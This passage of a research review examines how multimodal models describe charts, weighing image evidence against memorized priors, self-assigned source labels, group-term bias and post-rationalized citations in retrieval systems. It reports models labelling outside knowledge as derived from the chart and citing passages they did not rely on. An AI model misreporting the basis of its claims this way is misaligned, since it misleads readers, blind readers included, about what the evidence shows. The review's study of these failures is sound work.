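Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *Pixels Versus Priors*, examined how visual input competes with prior knowledge in three smaller multimodal models of about 7 billion parameters each. Their images show everyday objects, half of them edited to contradict common knowledge, such as a blue strawberry or a fly larger than a strawberry. For each image, the researchers asked the models about the object shown ("What color is this strawberry?") or about the object in general ("What color are most strawberries?").

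Here the models usually relied on the image more than on their prior knowledge. When asked about the object shown, they named the altered colour correctly 82% to 84% of the time. When asked about the object in general, they should have answered from memory. They got 84% to 87% of the colours right with ordinary images, but this fell to between 38% and 47% with altered images, often because they gave the colour in the picture.

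A model processes its input in a series of layers and normally turns only the last layer's output into words. To see what it would have answered at an earlier layer, the researchers computed *W*<sub>U</sub>*σ*(*h*<sub>*l*</sub>), where *h*<sub>*l*</sub> is the model's internal state at layer *l*, *σ* is its final normalization step, and *W*<sub>U</sub> is the matrix that converts a state into scores for possible next words. When the question was about strawberries in general and the picture showed a blue one, the score for "red" typically rose in the middle and later layers before "blue" overtook it near the end. The higher-scoring colour changed in 58% of the colour cases for LLaVA-Next, but in only 25% for Qwen2-VL and 11% for Janus-Pro.

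The researchers could also change how much each model relied on the image or on memory. They showed the model an altered image with the "this" question and the "most" question, subtracted its internal state for "most" from its state for "this", and averaged the difference over many images. Adding this average to the model's state at selected layers pushed its answers towards the image, and subtracting it pushed them towards memory. Among colour questions the models had got wrong, the push towards the image corrected 90% to 94%, and the push towards memory corrected 46% to 57%.

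So a model can hold both answers at once, and which one it gives depends on the question and on processing in the later layers. This makes the scratchpad result less puzzling, but it doesn't explain bluffbench, where the models answered from memory instead of from the chart. Bluffbench used different models and a different task. The colour of a strawberry fills much of the picture, whereas a correlation is a relation among many small points. The bluffbench models had also just written code naming a familiar dataset, which may have strengthened their expectations. These explanations are guesses, and testing them would mean applying the same methods to charts.

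### Charts redrawn with new numbers

Bluffbench uses stark reversals that few people will meet in practice. *CHARTOGRAPHER* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) changed the numbers in more ordinary charts. The researchers took 440 questions about 321 charts from three published collections and had a model rebuild each chart as data and drawing code, with people reviewing the difficult cases. A program then produced ten new versions of each chart, with different data but the same design, and calculated the new answers from the data. Models did about as well on copies of every chart redrawn with the original numbers as on the originals, so the redrawing itself was probably not a major source of error.

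If a model had answered the original correctly, its answer to a new version could be right, wrong in a new way, or a repeat of the old answer that no longer applied. The averages for nine proprietary models were:

| Collection | Correct | Wrong in a new way | Old answer repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 92.9% | 6.6% | 0.5% |
| CharXiv | 72.6% | 21.4% | 6.0% |
| ChartMuseum | 57.9% | 32.7% | 9.4% |

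Six open-source models repeated the old answer more often, in 2.3% to 15.8% of cases. One chart shows the ages at which people take up various activities. When asked which "time waster" lasts longest, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same answer for the original chart and a changed version, and supported its answer about the changed version with details that fitted the original better.

A repeated answer may come from memory of the published chart, but when a question has only a few possible answers, a misreading will sometimes lead to the same one. Jiang and colleagues found that explanations for repeated answers reused far more claims about the original chart than explanations for other wrong answers did. Some of this overlap is expected when two explanations defend the same answer. The researchers say their analyses can't separate memorization from chance, misreading, faulty reasoning or a harder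 chart.

The study also leaves most of bluffbench's question open. Its new data were meant to stay plausible for the subject, so a model with sensible expectations had little reason to reject them. The repeated answers mainly suggest that models may have remembered particular charts. They can't show how often a model lets a general expectation override a surprising result.

### Why labels miss replaced evidence

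A reader can often recognize an added cause from the wording alone. Someone who reads "Deaths rose because of COVID-19" has reason to ask where the cause came from, even without seeing the chart. A model sorting its claims by source can use the same clue, and SPECULATIVE is the obvious label for an explanation that isn't in the input.

"Price rises with diamond size" offers no such clue, because a plot can support that kind of claim. A model that writes it about the inverted plot would probably label it DIRECT or DERIVED. This is an inference, since bluffbench did not ask for labels, but the models did present these claims as observations. The label would suit the kind of statement but misrepresent its basis, and it could harm a blind reader by making them think the chart establishes something it contradicts.

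A description's tone and detail don't help much either in judging whether it matches the chart. Couch and Altman show three answers by one model about a plot of tree height and circumference, in which the points form a curve. The answers are similar in length, tone and vocabulary, so a reader without the plot would struggle to pick out the only one that describes the curve.

Asking the model to describe the plot before interpreting it might expose some of these errors, because a program could flag contradictions between the two texts, like the one between the scratchpad and the final answer. Checking the claim against the plotted data would catch more. But when the data follow the expected pattern, the claim is correct whether the model read it from the plot or recalled it. Checking the claim can't show which happened, so Posit's researchers had to change the data to find out.

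## How much of a description does the model supply itself?

In *Chart-Supported or Model-Supplied?*, Eliza and Rahman varied how much evidence each model received about a chart but left the charts unchanged, unlike Posit's researchers, who altered the data behind a plot. The models then described the chart and labelled each claim by its basis. If models rely less on general knowledge when they have more evidence, the labels should show it.

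GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout each described 102 charts under four conditions, which gave 1,224 descriptions. A program found 17,755 source labels in them, or about 14.5 per description.

### Charts and conditions

The researchers picked the charts by hand from four collections for variety in chart type, orientation and number of data series. Each collection had its own kind of chart context.

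| Collection | Charts | Chart context |
|---|---|---|
| Our World in Data | 42 | Data table and an expert-written description or data story |
| VisText | 30 | Data table, scene graph (a structured list of the chart's parts) and human-written captions |
| HCI Alt Text Dataset, from papers on human–computer interaction | 20 | Alt text by the papers' authors |
| Olli Gallery, a set of examples for a screen-reader tool | 10 | Screen-reader outline and the code that defines the chart |

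Every model saw every chart under these conditions:

| Condition | Image | Chart context | Notice about missing context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image and context | Yes | Yes | No |
| Context only | No | Yes | No |
| Image only | Yes | No | No |
| Withheld context | Yes | No | Yes |

"Context" here means whatever the collection offered, which was sometimes very little. The alt text for one scatter plot of depression and social support included the variables and the two groups of people, but not whether the points sloped up or down. For the chart of female death rates from 1933 to 2023, the models received a table that covered only 2023 and ended, alphabetically, after Benin, so a model without the image couldn't see the ninety-year decline that the chart was about.

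### What the prompt asked for

The models worked in two stages. They first rated, from 0 to 5, how well the input covered the data values, the size of the trends and the chart's subject. They then wrote a description in four sections and put a label after each claim. The prompt, which used "metadata" for the chart context, defined the labels as follows:

| Label | Definition in the prompt | What the model had to add |
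|---|---|---|
| DIRECT | "verbatim or directly calculable from the provided metadata, no interpretation required" | Nothing |
| DERIVED | "an analysis you performed on the provided metadata or chart image" | What it computed or read |
| SPECULATIVE | "drawn from your general knowledge, not from anything provided" | The field or source it drew on |

The definitions of DIRECT and DERIVED overlap. The sum of a column is "directly calculable", which fits DIRECT, but the prompt also lists calculations as examples of DERIVED. Eliza and Rahman acknowledge this problem. The definition of DIRECT also leaves out the image. When Gemini 3.5 Flash had only the image of the chart from the survey on social and economic worries, it read the bar for finding a job as about 62% and labelled the claim DERIVED. When it had the data table instead, it gave 63% and labelled the claim DIRECT. The content hardly changed,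 and both claims rest on supplied evidence. The share of SPECULATIVE claims is therefore the most informative of the three for judging how much a model adds.

The instructions for the four sections asked for quite different things:

| Section | What the model had to cover |
|---|---|
| Contextual Insights | What the chart is, what field it belongs to, who produced it and why |
| Domain-Specific Explanations | What the values mean in that field and what background a reader needs |
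| Real-World Significance | Why the data matter, whom they affect, which decisions depend on them and what happens if the trend continues |
| Other | Any further observations |

### How the comparisons work

Charts differ in how much they invite explanation, so the researchers compared each chart with itself. For chart *i*, let *s<sub>i</sub>*(*A*) be the percentage of claims that carry a given label under condition *A*. The effect of moving from condition *B* to condition *A* is

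*d<sub>i</sub>* = *s<sub>i</sub>*(*A*) − *s<sub>i</sub>*(*B*)

and the study reports the average of *d<sub>i</sub>* over the charts. Suppose a model labels 6 of 15 claims DIRECT when it has the image and the context, and 4 of 16 when it has only the image. The shares are 40% and 25%, so this chart contributes +15 percentage points.

The researchers used a bootstrap to see how much an average depends on particular charts. A program draws a new set of charts at random from the original ones, in which some charts can appear more than once and others not at all, and computes the average difference for that set. It does this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the averages form the interval. If the interval includes zero, whether the average difference was positive or negative depended on which charts the program drew.

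These intervals don't apply to charts in general, because the researchers chose the charts for variety rather than sampling them from a larger population. They also don't account for how the results might change with a different prompt.

### What the models labelled as their own

The models labeled 73.9% of their claims under Real-World Significance as SPECULATIVE, compared with 13.8% under Contextual Insights. The Real-World Significance share ranged from 58.2% to 86.4% across the twelve combinations of model and condition, so every model presented most of that section as outside knowledge, even with the image and all the available context.

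More evidence made a much smaller difference. The table shows the average change in each label's share of the whole description, in percentage points, with the bootstrap interval in brackets.

| What changed | Model | SPECULATIVE | DERIVED | DIRECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context added to the image | Gemini 3.5 Flash | −2.4 [−4.9, 0.2] | −8.0 [−11.3, −4.8] | +10.4 [7.5, 13.3] |
| | GPT-5.4 | −6.2 [−7.9, −4.5] | −0.7 [−3.3, 1.8] | +6.9 [4.5, 9.3] |
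| | Llama 4 Scout | −1.3 [−4.2, 1.5] | −0.1 [−3.6, 3.2] | +1.4 [−2.1, 5.1] |
| Image added to the context | Gemini 3.5 Flash | −4.4 [−6.9, −2.0] | +8.5 [5.2, 11.8] | −4.0 [−6.5, −1.5] |
| | GPT-5.4 | +0.4 [−1.2, 1.9] | +2.3 [0.0, 4.5] | −2.7 [−4.9, −0.5] |
| | Llama 4 Scout | −8.9 [−12.0, −5.7] | +6.4 [3.1, 9.6] | +2.5 [−1.1, 5.9] |
| Withheld-context prompt instead of image-only prompt | Gemini 3.5 Flash | +1.1 [−1.0, 3.2] | −6.6 [−9.1, −4.1] | +5.5 [3.6, 7.4] |
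| | GPT-5.4 | −0.4 [−2.3, 1.5] | −3.2 [−5.5, −0.9] | +3.5 [1.2, 6.0] |
| | Llama 4 Scout | +2.7 [−0.3, 5.7] | +1.8 [−1.7, 5.3] | −4.5 [−7.9, −1.0] |

With added context, Gemini's DIRECT share rose, mostly offset by a fall in its DERIVED share, as one would expect if exact figures from a table replaced estimates from the picture. GPT-5.4 was the only model whose SPECULATIVE share clearly fell. It dropped 6.2 points, or a little under one claim in a description of average length, but the model may have made just as many speculative claims as before. If 5 of a description's 15 claims are SPECULATIVE and the context prompts three more DIRECT claims, the SPECULATIVE share falls from 33% to 28% although all five speculative claims remain. The number of claims per 100 words did not change in a consistent direction across the models.

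Adding the image produced the study's largest fall in the share of SPECULATIVE claims, 8.9 points for Llama 4 Scout. Gemini's share also fell, while GPT-5.4's barely changed. All three models made proportionally more DERIVED claims, though the interval for GPT-5.4 reaches zero. This is probably because the image gave them trends to read, especially where the context was as limited as a one-sentence alt text or a table for a single year. A model that can't see a trend has less to report and may add background instead.

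When the prompt said that context was withheld but the evidence stayed the same, none of the models clearly changed its SPECULATIVE share. Gemini and GPT-5.4 labelled more claims DIRECT and fewer DERIVED, while Llama 4 Scout labelled fewer DIRECT. For Gemini and GPT-5.4, the increase in DIRECT was about half as large as the increase when they received the context. Part of that larger increase could therefore reflect how the models interpreted the labels rather than what they took from the tables and captions.

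### A notice that did not produce caution

The withheld-context prompt told the model that the researchers had deliberately withheld the chart's accessibility metadata. Knowing this might reasonably make a reader more careful, so Eliza and Rahman looked for signs of caution by counting expressions of uncertainty, refusals to draw a conclusion and requests for the missing information. They also counted causal wording within SPECULATIVE claims. They found no consistent increase in caution across the three models.

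The models' average ratings of their own evidence rose on the scale from 0 to 5, from 1.16 to 1.73 for Gemini, from 1.63 to 2.21 for Llama 4 Scout and from 1.83 to 2.86 for GPT-5.4. They rated the evidence as more complete even though the image was the same as before and they now had information that something was missing.

Other differences between the two prompts may explain this. The image-only prompt listed every possible item and marked the missing ones, while the withheld-context prompt had no list. A model that has just read a long list of missing items may well rate its evidence lower than one that has read a single sentence about them. The withheld-context prompt also described the task as an evaluation and a "metacognition test", and the version printed in the supplement lacks the instruction not to describe colours and bar heights.

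Both prompts also told the models not to guess at missing material, so the comparison doesn't show how a notice would affect a model that had received no such warning. Eliza and Rahman conclude only that this particular wording did not reliably make the models cautious. A developer who wants a model to hold back when evidence is missing would be unwise to rely on a similar notice alone, but a notice with exact instructions for that case might work better.

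### How far the prompt produced the result

The prompt behind the 73.9% instructed models to generate insights "based on your knowledge and the provided metadata", and then to say who the data affect and what happens if the trend continues. A chart of past death rates doesn't contain those answers, so a model that tries to give them has to go beyond the chart, and SPECULATIVE is the accurate label for the result. The 73.9% is therefore not the share of a chart description that models invent when left to themselves.

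However, the instructions for Real-World Significance also required every claim in the section to rest on the "provided domain story and stakeholder context", meaning an expert's account of the data and a note on who uses them. The study's list of materials includes an expert account only for the Our World in Data charts, and it includes no stakeholder notes. For most charts, then, the models could either leave the section nearly empty or fill it from general knowledge. They mostly filled it, although GPT-5.4 sometimes added that the supplied material did not identify the chart's audience or the decisions that depended on it.

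The figure is therefore better evidence of how these models respond in one situation than of how they describe charts in general. When asked why a chart matters and given little information that bears on the answer, they answer anyway and label most of the answer as coming from outside the evidence. This situation is fairly common in ordinary use, since people who ask about a chart often want to know what it means.

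The low figure for Contextual Insights also reflects what the prompt asked for. The models could answer from the input, because a title, axis labels and a source line usually show what a chart is and who made it. The two sections differ by 60 points, whereas adding the image or the context never lowered the SPECULATIVE share of a whole description by more than 9 points. The comparison is rough because only the second figure covers whole descriptions, but it suggests that a developer who wants less outside interpretation should look at what the prompt asks for before looking at how much evidence it includes.

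The choice of charts may have raised the figure as well. About two in five came from Our World in Data, which covers subjects such as mortality and emissions. Training data includes a great deal about the causes of such trends, and models would probably add less to a description of a small firm's monthly orders. The pooled percentage also gives more weight to a model that writes more claims. Every description carried labels, so the study can't show whether having to label claims changed what the models wrote. All three developers now have newer models, which may respond differently to the same prompt.

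Because the models labelled their own claims, one that they wrongly called DERIVED lowers the SPECULATIVE share just as a well-supported claim does.

### Descriptions without the invitation

*ChartFI* used a plainer prompt with no such invitation. Wang and colleagues tested it on seven models, two of which, GPT-5.4 and Llama 4 Scout, were also in Eliza and Rahman's study. The models rarely offered explanations, and they strongly favoured level 1 content, the open-source models most of all. Wang and colleagues set the 150-word minimum because without it the descriptions tended to be too short to cover the chart.

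"Strongly favoured" needs some qualification. The benchmark's informativeness score gives construction little weight, so a description with half its points at level 1 would score roughly 0.2. The seven models averaged between 0.27 and 0.32, so most of their points must have been at higher levels. The score can't show how many were at level 4, because statistics, trends and context have similar weights. The background that the models added was often generic. One example is a remark that larger models benefit from stronger reasoning ability, with no link to the results in the chart.

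People, like models, can write a lot about a chart's construction. The descriptions that Wang and colleagues obtained from the charts' makers contained proportionally more about construction than the benchmark's reference texts did.

The contrast with Eliza and Rahman's results fits the view that the request largely determines how much a model adds, but doesn't prove it. The subject of the charts may also matter. Of the 896 charts in *ChartFI*, 714 came from computer science papers, and explaining why one algorithm beat another takes specialist knowledge of the experiment, whereas the cause of a jump in deaths in 2020 is common knowledge. The two studies also measured different things, since one had a judge model rate the quality of explanations and the other counted labels. Giving both prompts to the same models for the same charts would separate the effect of the request from that of the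 subject.

Models may also differ in what they include unprompted. In 2024, *Are Large Vision Language Models up to the Challenge of Chart Comprehension* reported that GPT-4V's chart summaries were longer and tended to cover the chart's construction and trends, while Gemini's were shorter, with more statistics and domain-specific information. Claude 3's fell in between. These models are now old, so their ranking matters less than the fact that similar systems produced different kinds of summaries.

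The more recent *Same Chart, Different Story* (Rahman, Wu and colleagues, 2026) detects added interpretation without asking models to label anything. (Mizanur Rahman is not the Rahman who worked with Eliza.) The study kept the chart the same and changed only one term in the prompt, the social group that the chart was supposedly about. It tested 12 models on 820 charts that contained no information about the group, using pairs of terms for race, income, age, religion, immigration status and gender. In one example, GPT-4o described a fall in youth unemployment as a "substantial improvement" when the prompt mentioned White youth. When the prompt mentioned Black youth, it described the same line as showing a "lack of meaningful progress".

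The chart can't explain such a difference, so it must come from the model's response to the group term. To measure it across thousands of pairs, the researchers masked the group terms in both texts and used a program to score how much the meanings differed, with 0 for identical texts. They treated anything above 0.10 as a notable shift. For race, GPT-5 averaged 0.21 and exceeded the threshold in about 90% of pairs. Claude 4 Sonnet averaged only 0.02 for race but 0.25 for religion, so a model that is consistent about one attribute may not be consistent about another.

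These scores measure how much two texts differ, not what share of the content the model added. Two texts can differ because one interprets the trend more harshly, or because they select different facts from the chart. The measure can also miss additions, since two descriptions that give the same unsupported cause will look alike.

Rahman and colleagues reduced the differences by hiding the group term while a model extracted evidence from the chart, then having the model write both descriptions from that evidence. For race, the average difference fell from 0.15 to 0.06 for GPT-4o and from 0.16 to 0.04 for Gemini 3 Flash. Some of this improvement comes from the method's additional requirement that the two descriptions keep the same meaning and structure. The method would not remove a cause that the model adds to both descriptions.

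## Can a model say correctly what its own claims rest on?

*Chart-Supported or Model-Supplied?* had models label their own claims and did not validate the labels. The usefulness of a DERIVED label to a reader therefore depends on how well a model can report what its claims rest on.

A label can be wrong about what the supplied evidence supports, which anyone with the evidence can check, or about how the model arrived at the claim, which nobody can tell from the text alone. The prompt's definitions mixed the two, since DIRECT was mainly about what the input contains and DERIVED about what the model did.

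### Twelve descriptions of one chart

The study's supplement prints full descriptions of four charts. One is the survey chart titled "Which of the following social and economic issues concern you the most?", where finding a job has a share of 0.63 and the environment 0.37. Similar claims often received different labels across the chart's twelve descriptions.

| Model | Input | Claim | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
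| Llama 4 Scout | Image only | The environment is the top concern, at around 0.6, and finding a job is at around 0.35 | DERIVED |
| GPT-5.4 | Image only | Worry about jobs can signal economic insecurity | SPECULATIVE |
| GPT-5.4 | Image, with a notice that context was withheld | Worry about jobs suggests that economic insecurity or the labour market matters to respondents | DERIVED |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Context only | Worry about jobs shows the importance of employment policy | DERIVED, with SPECULATIVE inside the same tag |
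| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Image and context | The caption mentions Maslow's hierarchy, which suggests that finding a job is a basic need | DIRECT |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Context only | Worry about jobs fits Maslow's hierarchy of needs | SPECULATIVE |

Llama 4 Scout swapped the two tallest bars. In its tag, the model cited the chart image as the basis, which is probably accurate, since 0.6 and 0.35 are close to the real heights. It seems to have read the heights and attached them to the wrong names, so the DERIVED label may be right about what the model did, even though the chart contradicts the claim. Later in the same description, the model repeated that the environment was a top priority, but labeled this SPECULATIVE and cited general knowledge. A reader who trusted DERIVED claims and discounted SPECULATIVE ones would have accepted the more precise version of the mistake.

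GPT-5.4 saw the same image both times, and only the prompt changed. Its second sentence is a little closer to the chart than its first, but both go beyond it, because the chart shows which issues people chose but not why. In the note with the DERIVED label, the model pointed out that finding a job is the tallest bar, which is true but doesn't establish anything about insecurity. The model made the same label switch for a remark that people worry about long-term sustainability as well as money. Across the study, the withheld-context prompt did not clearly change GPT-5.4's share of SPECULATIVE claims, so other claims may have switched the opposite way.

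Gemini broke the rule of one label per claim. It wrote DERIVED, then added SPECULATIVE and the words "economic policy" in the space meant for explaining what it had computed. This may be the most informative label of the six, because the ranking comes from the data but the policy conclusion does not. However, a program that records the label only as DERIVED leaves the policy conclusion out of the SPECULATIVE total.

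Gemini had the caption that mentions Maslow in both of its last two cases. Its labels are defensible, since the sentence tagged DIRECT reports what the caption mentions and the one tagged SPECULATIVE offers the theory as background, although Gemini noted in the latter tag that the caption hinted at it too. DIRECT could still mislead readers into thinking the survey found something about human needs, when the source is a remark by the caption's writer.

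### Outside knowledge with an evidence label

The errors are clearer for other charts in the supplement, such as an area chart of unemployment from 2000 to 2010. Its image has no title, and its vertical axis is labelled only "count". Given only the image, GPT-5.4 wrote that the topic could not be determined. Gemini wrote that the chart counted unemployed people, labelled the claim DERIVED, and cited the two axis labels as its basis, though unemployment appears in neither. In its next sentence, labelled SPECULATIVE, Gemini wrote that the chart resembled a well-known unemployment dataset that visualization libraries use as an example, which is a more likely basis for the claim. The claim was correct, so checking its accuracy would not have exposed the wrong DERIVED label.

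Gemini made a similar error with the chart of female death rates, again from the image alone. It attributed the fall in Japan's rates to rapid economic development and universal healthcare and labelled this DERIVED, though in the tag it noted only that Japan's line started high and ended low. It correctly labelled its COVID-19 explanation for the 2020–2021 spike SPECULATIVE. But further down it wrote that the spike showed how outbreaks of infectious disease can disrupt progress in health, and labelled that DERIVED, with the spike as its basis. The second claim depends on the first, so the model presented an explanation from outside the chart as part of a reading of it.

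In the errors about Japan and the spike, as in GPT-5.4's about economic insecurity, the note describes something that is on the chart, such as a tall bar or a falling line. The label then covers the interpretation as well as the observation.

Other labels understate what the input supports. GPT-5.4 warned that nobody should generalize confidently from the survey chart without knowing the country or sampling method. It labelled this warning SPECULATIVE when given only the image, but labelled a very similar one DIRECT when given only the context. The country and sampling method were visibly missing from both inputs.

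Four of the 102 charts are too few to estimate an error rate, and these examples are the conspicuous ones. But Eliza and Rahman have put all 1,224 descriptions online, so independent annotators could label a random sample and compare their labels with the models'.

### The number check

The study includes one automatic comparison with the data. It covers the 76 charts that came with machine-readable reference values, such as a data table or a screen-reader outline. A program extracted every number from the claims labelled DIRECT and looked for a similar number in the reference material. A generated number *y* matched a reference value *x* if

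|*y* − *x*| ≤ max(0.5, 0.02|*x*|)

The allowance is 2% of the reference value if that value is above 25, and 0.5 otherwise. *Numeric agreement* is the number of matches divided by the total count of numbers the program extracted.

| Model | Matched | Extracted | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 872 | 1,094 | 79.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,738 | 2,199 | 79.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 654 | 917 | 71.3% |
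| All | 3,264 | 4,210 | 77.5% |

The researchers also compared each chart with itself across conditions, as they did for the labels. The changes below are in percentage points, with bootstrap intervals in brackets.

| What changed | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context added to the image | +1.7 [−3.8, 6.9] | +4.5 [0.1, 9.2] | +6.6 [1.1, 12.3] |
| Image added to the context | −4.8 [−9.0, −1.1] | +0.4 [−3.9, 4.7] | −0.2 [−4.9, 4.9] |
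| Withheld-context prompt instead of image-only prompt | +1.8 [−1.1, 4.9] | −1.2 [−4.5, 2.4] | +1.3 [−2.9, 5.4] |

Agreement rose for GPT-5.4 and Llama 4 Scout when they received the chart context, as one would expect if they copied figures from it. It fell for Gemini when the image was added to the context, which is harder to explain. All these comparisons are complicated by the models' labels, which determine which numbers the program checks. A model that changed the label on its least reliable estimates from DIRECT to DERIVED would raise its agreement without making any number more accurate.

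The rule is also very lenient with small numbers, as arithmetic that isn't in the paper shows. The shares for finding a job (0.63) and the environment (0.37) differ by only 0.26, which is less than 0.5, so the rule would accept one as a match for the other. Llama 4 Scout's figure of 0.6 for the environment would pass even against the environment's own value, since it is off by only 0.23, but the program never examined that figure because the model had labelled the claim DERIVED. The values in this chart's table run from 0.01 to 0.63, so every share from 0 to 1 lies within 0.5 of at least one of them.

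Similar problems arise with other units. In the data for the death-rate chart, the rate for 10-year-old girls in the Americas is about 0.16 per 1,000, but a description that gave 0.6, nearly four times as much, would pass. If the program also checked years, it would allow an error of 40 years for a date around 2000. The rule can also reject correct numbers. Unless the program first converted percentages to shares, "63%" would fail against a table entry of 0.63, because 63 and 0.63 differ by 62.37.

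The penguin scatter plot, with 342 birds drawn and 344 in its table, is a milder case. An exact comparison would tell the two totals apart, but the study's rule accepts every count from either source:

| Birds | On the plot | In the table | Difference | Allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 342 | 344 | 2 | 6.88 |
| Adelie | 151 | 152 | 1 | 3.04 |
| Gentoo | 123 | 124 | 1 | 2.48 |
| Chinstrap | 68 | 68 | 0 | 1.36 |

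The check therefore can't tell which of the two sources a count came from.

The check can catch a large number that isn't close to anything in the reference material, and it applies the same rule to every model. But 77.5% isn't the share of DIRECT claims that are correct, because a matching number may belong to the wrong category, as Eliza and Rahman point out, and a number that fails may be correct in another unit. The check doesn't validate the labels either, because a figure from the model's training data will match just as well as one copied from the table, and the program doesn't check DERIVED or SPECULATIVE claims.

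### Citations fitted after the answer

Research on text has examined more thoroughly whether models report their sources correctly. Much of it concerns *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a system finds documents relevant to a question and a model uses them to answer, often citing a document for each statement. Such a citation is a more specific version of DIRECT.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, separated two properties of a citation. A citation is *correct* if the cited document supports the statement, and *faithful* if the document also influenced the statement. ("Faithful" here does not mean consistent with the source.) Suppose a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document that says so. It may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have already had the answer and then found a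 document that agreed, which Wallat and colleagues call *post-rationalization*. The text and the citation would be identical in both cases.

Researchers tested whether Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to give answers with citations, cited the passages it had used. The model first answered questions from five retrieved passages. The researchers then added a short phrase that it had cited, typically two to four tokens long, to a different passage and asked again. The phrase alone gave no real support, so a model citing what it had used should have ignored it. Command R+ cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when that passage was a random one, 57% when the model had marked it as relevant but had not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

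These rates need a comparison with what happens when nobody adds a phrase, which Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, supplied. They subtracted the rate at which a model cites the passage anyway:

effect of the phrase = *P*(cites the passage | phrase added) − *P*(cites the passage | no phrase)

In Khan and Bhuyan's experiment, some of the passages tested were ones the model had already cited elsewhere. Their base model cited between 79% and 90% of these somewhere in its new answer when the phrase was added, and all of them when it was not, because the researchers had chosen passages that had citations. Without that comparison, the 79% to 90% would look like widespread post-rationalization. When they counted only citations attached to the statement in question, adding the phrase had a positive effect of about 11 to 20 points. The 55% for Command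 R+ is therefore hard to interpret without a similar comparison.

The test with relevant but uncited passages doesn't have this problem, since the rate without the phrase is zero by design. Khan and Bhuyan ran it on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and on three search agents that other researchers trained from it by rewarding correct final answers. To the uncited passage, they added the longest four-word phrase from a statement, measured in characters. The table shows how often each model moved its citation to the altered passage.

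| Question set | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (other web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Training for correct answers did not make the citations more reliable, although differences of less than about seven points could have gone undetected. The rates are far below the 57% for Command R+, but the two studies used different models, phrases and scoring, so the lower rates don't show that models have improved.

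In one of Khan and Bhuyan's examples, the base model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, even though the article about Ledger was still available.

The example shows that a small change in wording can move a citation, but not that the model knew the answer beforehand. The model could have learned it from the article and then chosen what to cite by matching words. The cartoon summary already mentioned the Joker, so adding Ledger's name may also have made the summary look like weak support for the answer. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes the added phrase doesn't change how the model reaches its answer. The percentages are best read as measuring how easily wording sways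 citations, and only indirectly as measuring post-rationalization.

### Traces of the source inside a model

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that inputs and outputs can never show whether a citation is faithful, so researchers have to look inside the model. The paper uses activation patching, which replaces part of a model's internal state during one run with the corresponding part from another to see how the output changes. It identifies components that influence whether the model cites a document, and adjusting them could make the model add missing citations.

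Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, tested whether they could tell from a model's internal state if an answer came from the text it was given or from memory. To get examples in which only one source was possible, they took passages from Wikipedia and checked whether the model could name a person, place or other entity without seeing the passage. They removed the name from the passage if the model could produce it, so that it had to recall the name, and otherwise left it in, so that the model had to read it. This gave between 24,000 and 27,000 examples for each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

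They then trained a *probe*, a small classifier that takes the model's internal state as input. Their main version combines the states *h*<sub>*l*</sub> from all layers, using learned weights *α*<sub>*l*</sub>, and computes

*p* = *σ*(*w* · Σ<sub>*l*</sub> *α*<sub>*l*</sub>*h*<sub>*l*</sub> + *b*)

where *p* is the estimated probability that the answer came from memory, *w* and *b* are learned, and *σ* turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. This probe scored between 0.91 and 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect, depending on the model and on which word of the answer it examined. Classifiers that saw only the passage's text scored between 0.65 and 0.68, so differences in wording explain part of the result but not most of it.

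The probe did less well when a passage's wording was misleading. Its score fell to 0.72 in one test where the passage contained the answer but in an unrelated context, much like the altered passages in the citation experiments. A more complex probe's score fell to 0.54, barely better than guessing.

Answers that could have come from either source are the hardest to judge. Brink and colleagues gave models passages containing facts the models had already learned, and the probe attributed 87% of the answers to the passage. The correct figure is unknown because both sources were available, so the result depends on the probe being accurate. The same uncertainty applies to Gemini and Maslow's hierarchy, which was in the caption and almost certainly in Gemini's training data.

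Even if a model has learned a fact, its answer may not rest on that fact. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites earlier research on six models. In more than 60% of cases, putting a passage before a question caused the models not to use an answer they had learned, even if the passage was irrelevant.

Even when a probe can detect a claim's source, the model may not be able to report it. The probe reads the model's internal state directly, while a source label is more text that the model generates. According to *LUMOS* (2026), studies of model internals consistently find an "expression gap", meaning that models hold information that doesn't appear in what they write. This finding is about knowledge in general, so it gives some reason to doubt the labels models assign to their own claims but doesn't measure how often those labels are wrong.

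### How far this applies to charts

The citation results probably apply best to claims based on captions, tables and other text. A model that chooses citations by matching words could also label a claim DIRECT just because the caption uses similar words. Researchers could test this by adding a phrase to a caption and seeing which labels change. A trend in an image has no words to match, so to test claims based on the image, they would have to alter the plotted data, as Posit's researchers did, and see whether the claims labelled DERIVED change too.

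The tasks also differ in whether a model could mark a statement as coming from memory. Khan and Bhuyan required exactly one citation for every sentence, and a model that lacked evidence could only decline to answer. The chart prompt offered the label SPECULATIVE for statements from memory, and the models used it often, so the rate of misleading labels on charts could be lower than the rate of misleading citations. But Gemini still chose DERIVED when it wrote that the untitled chart counted unemployed people.

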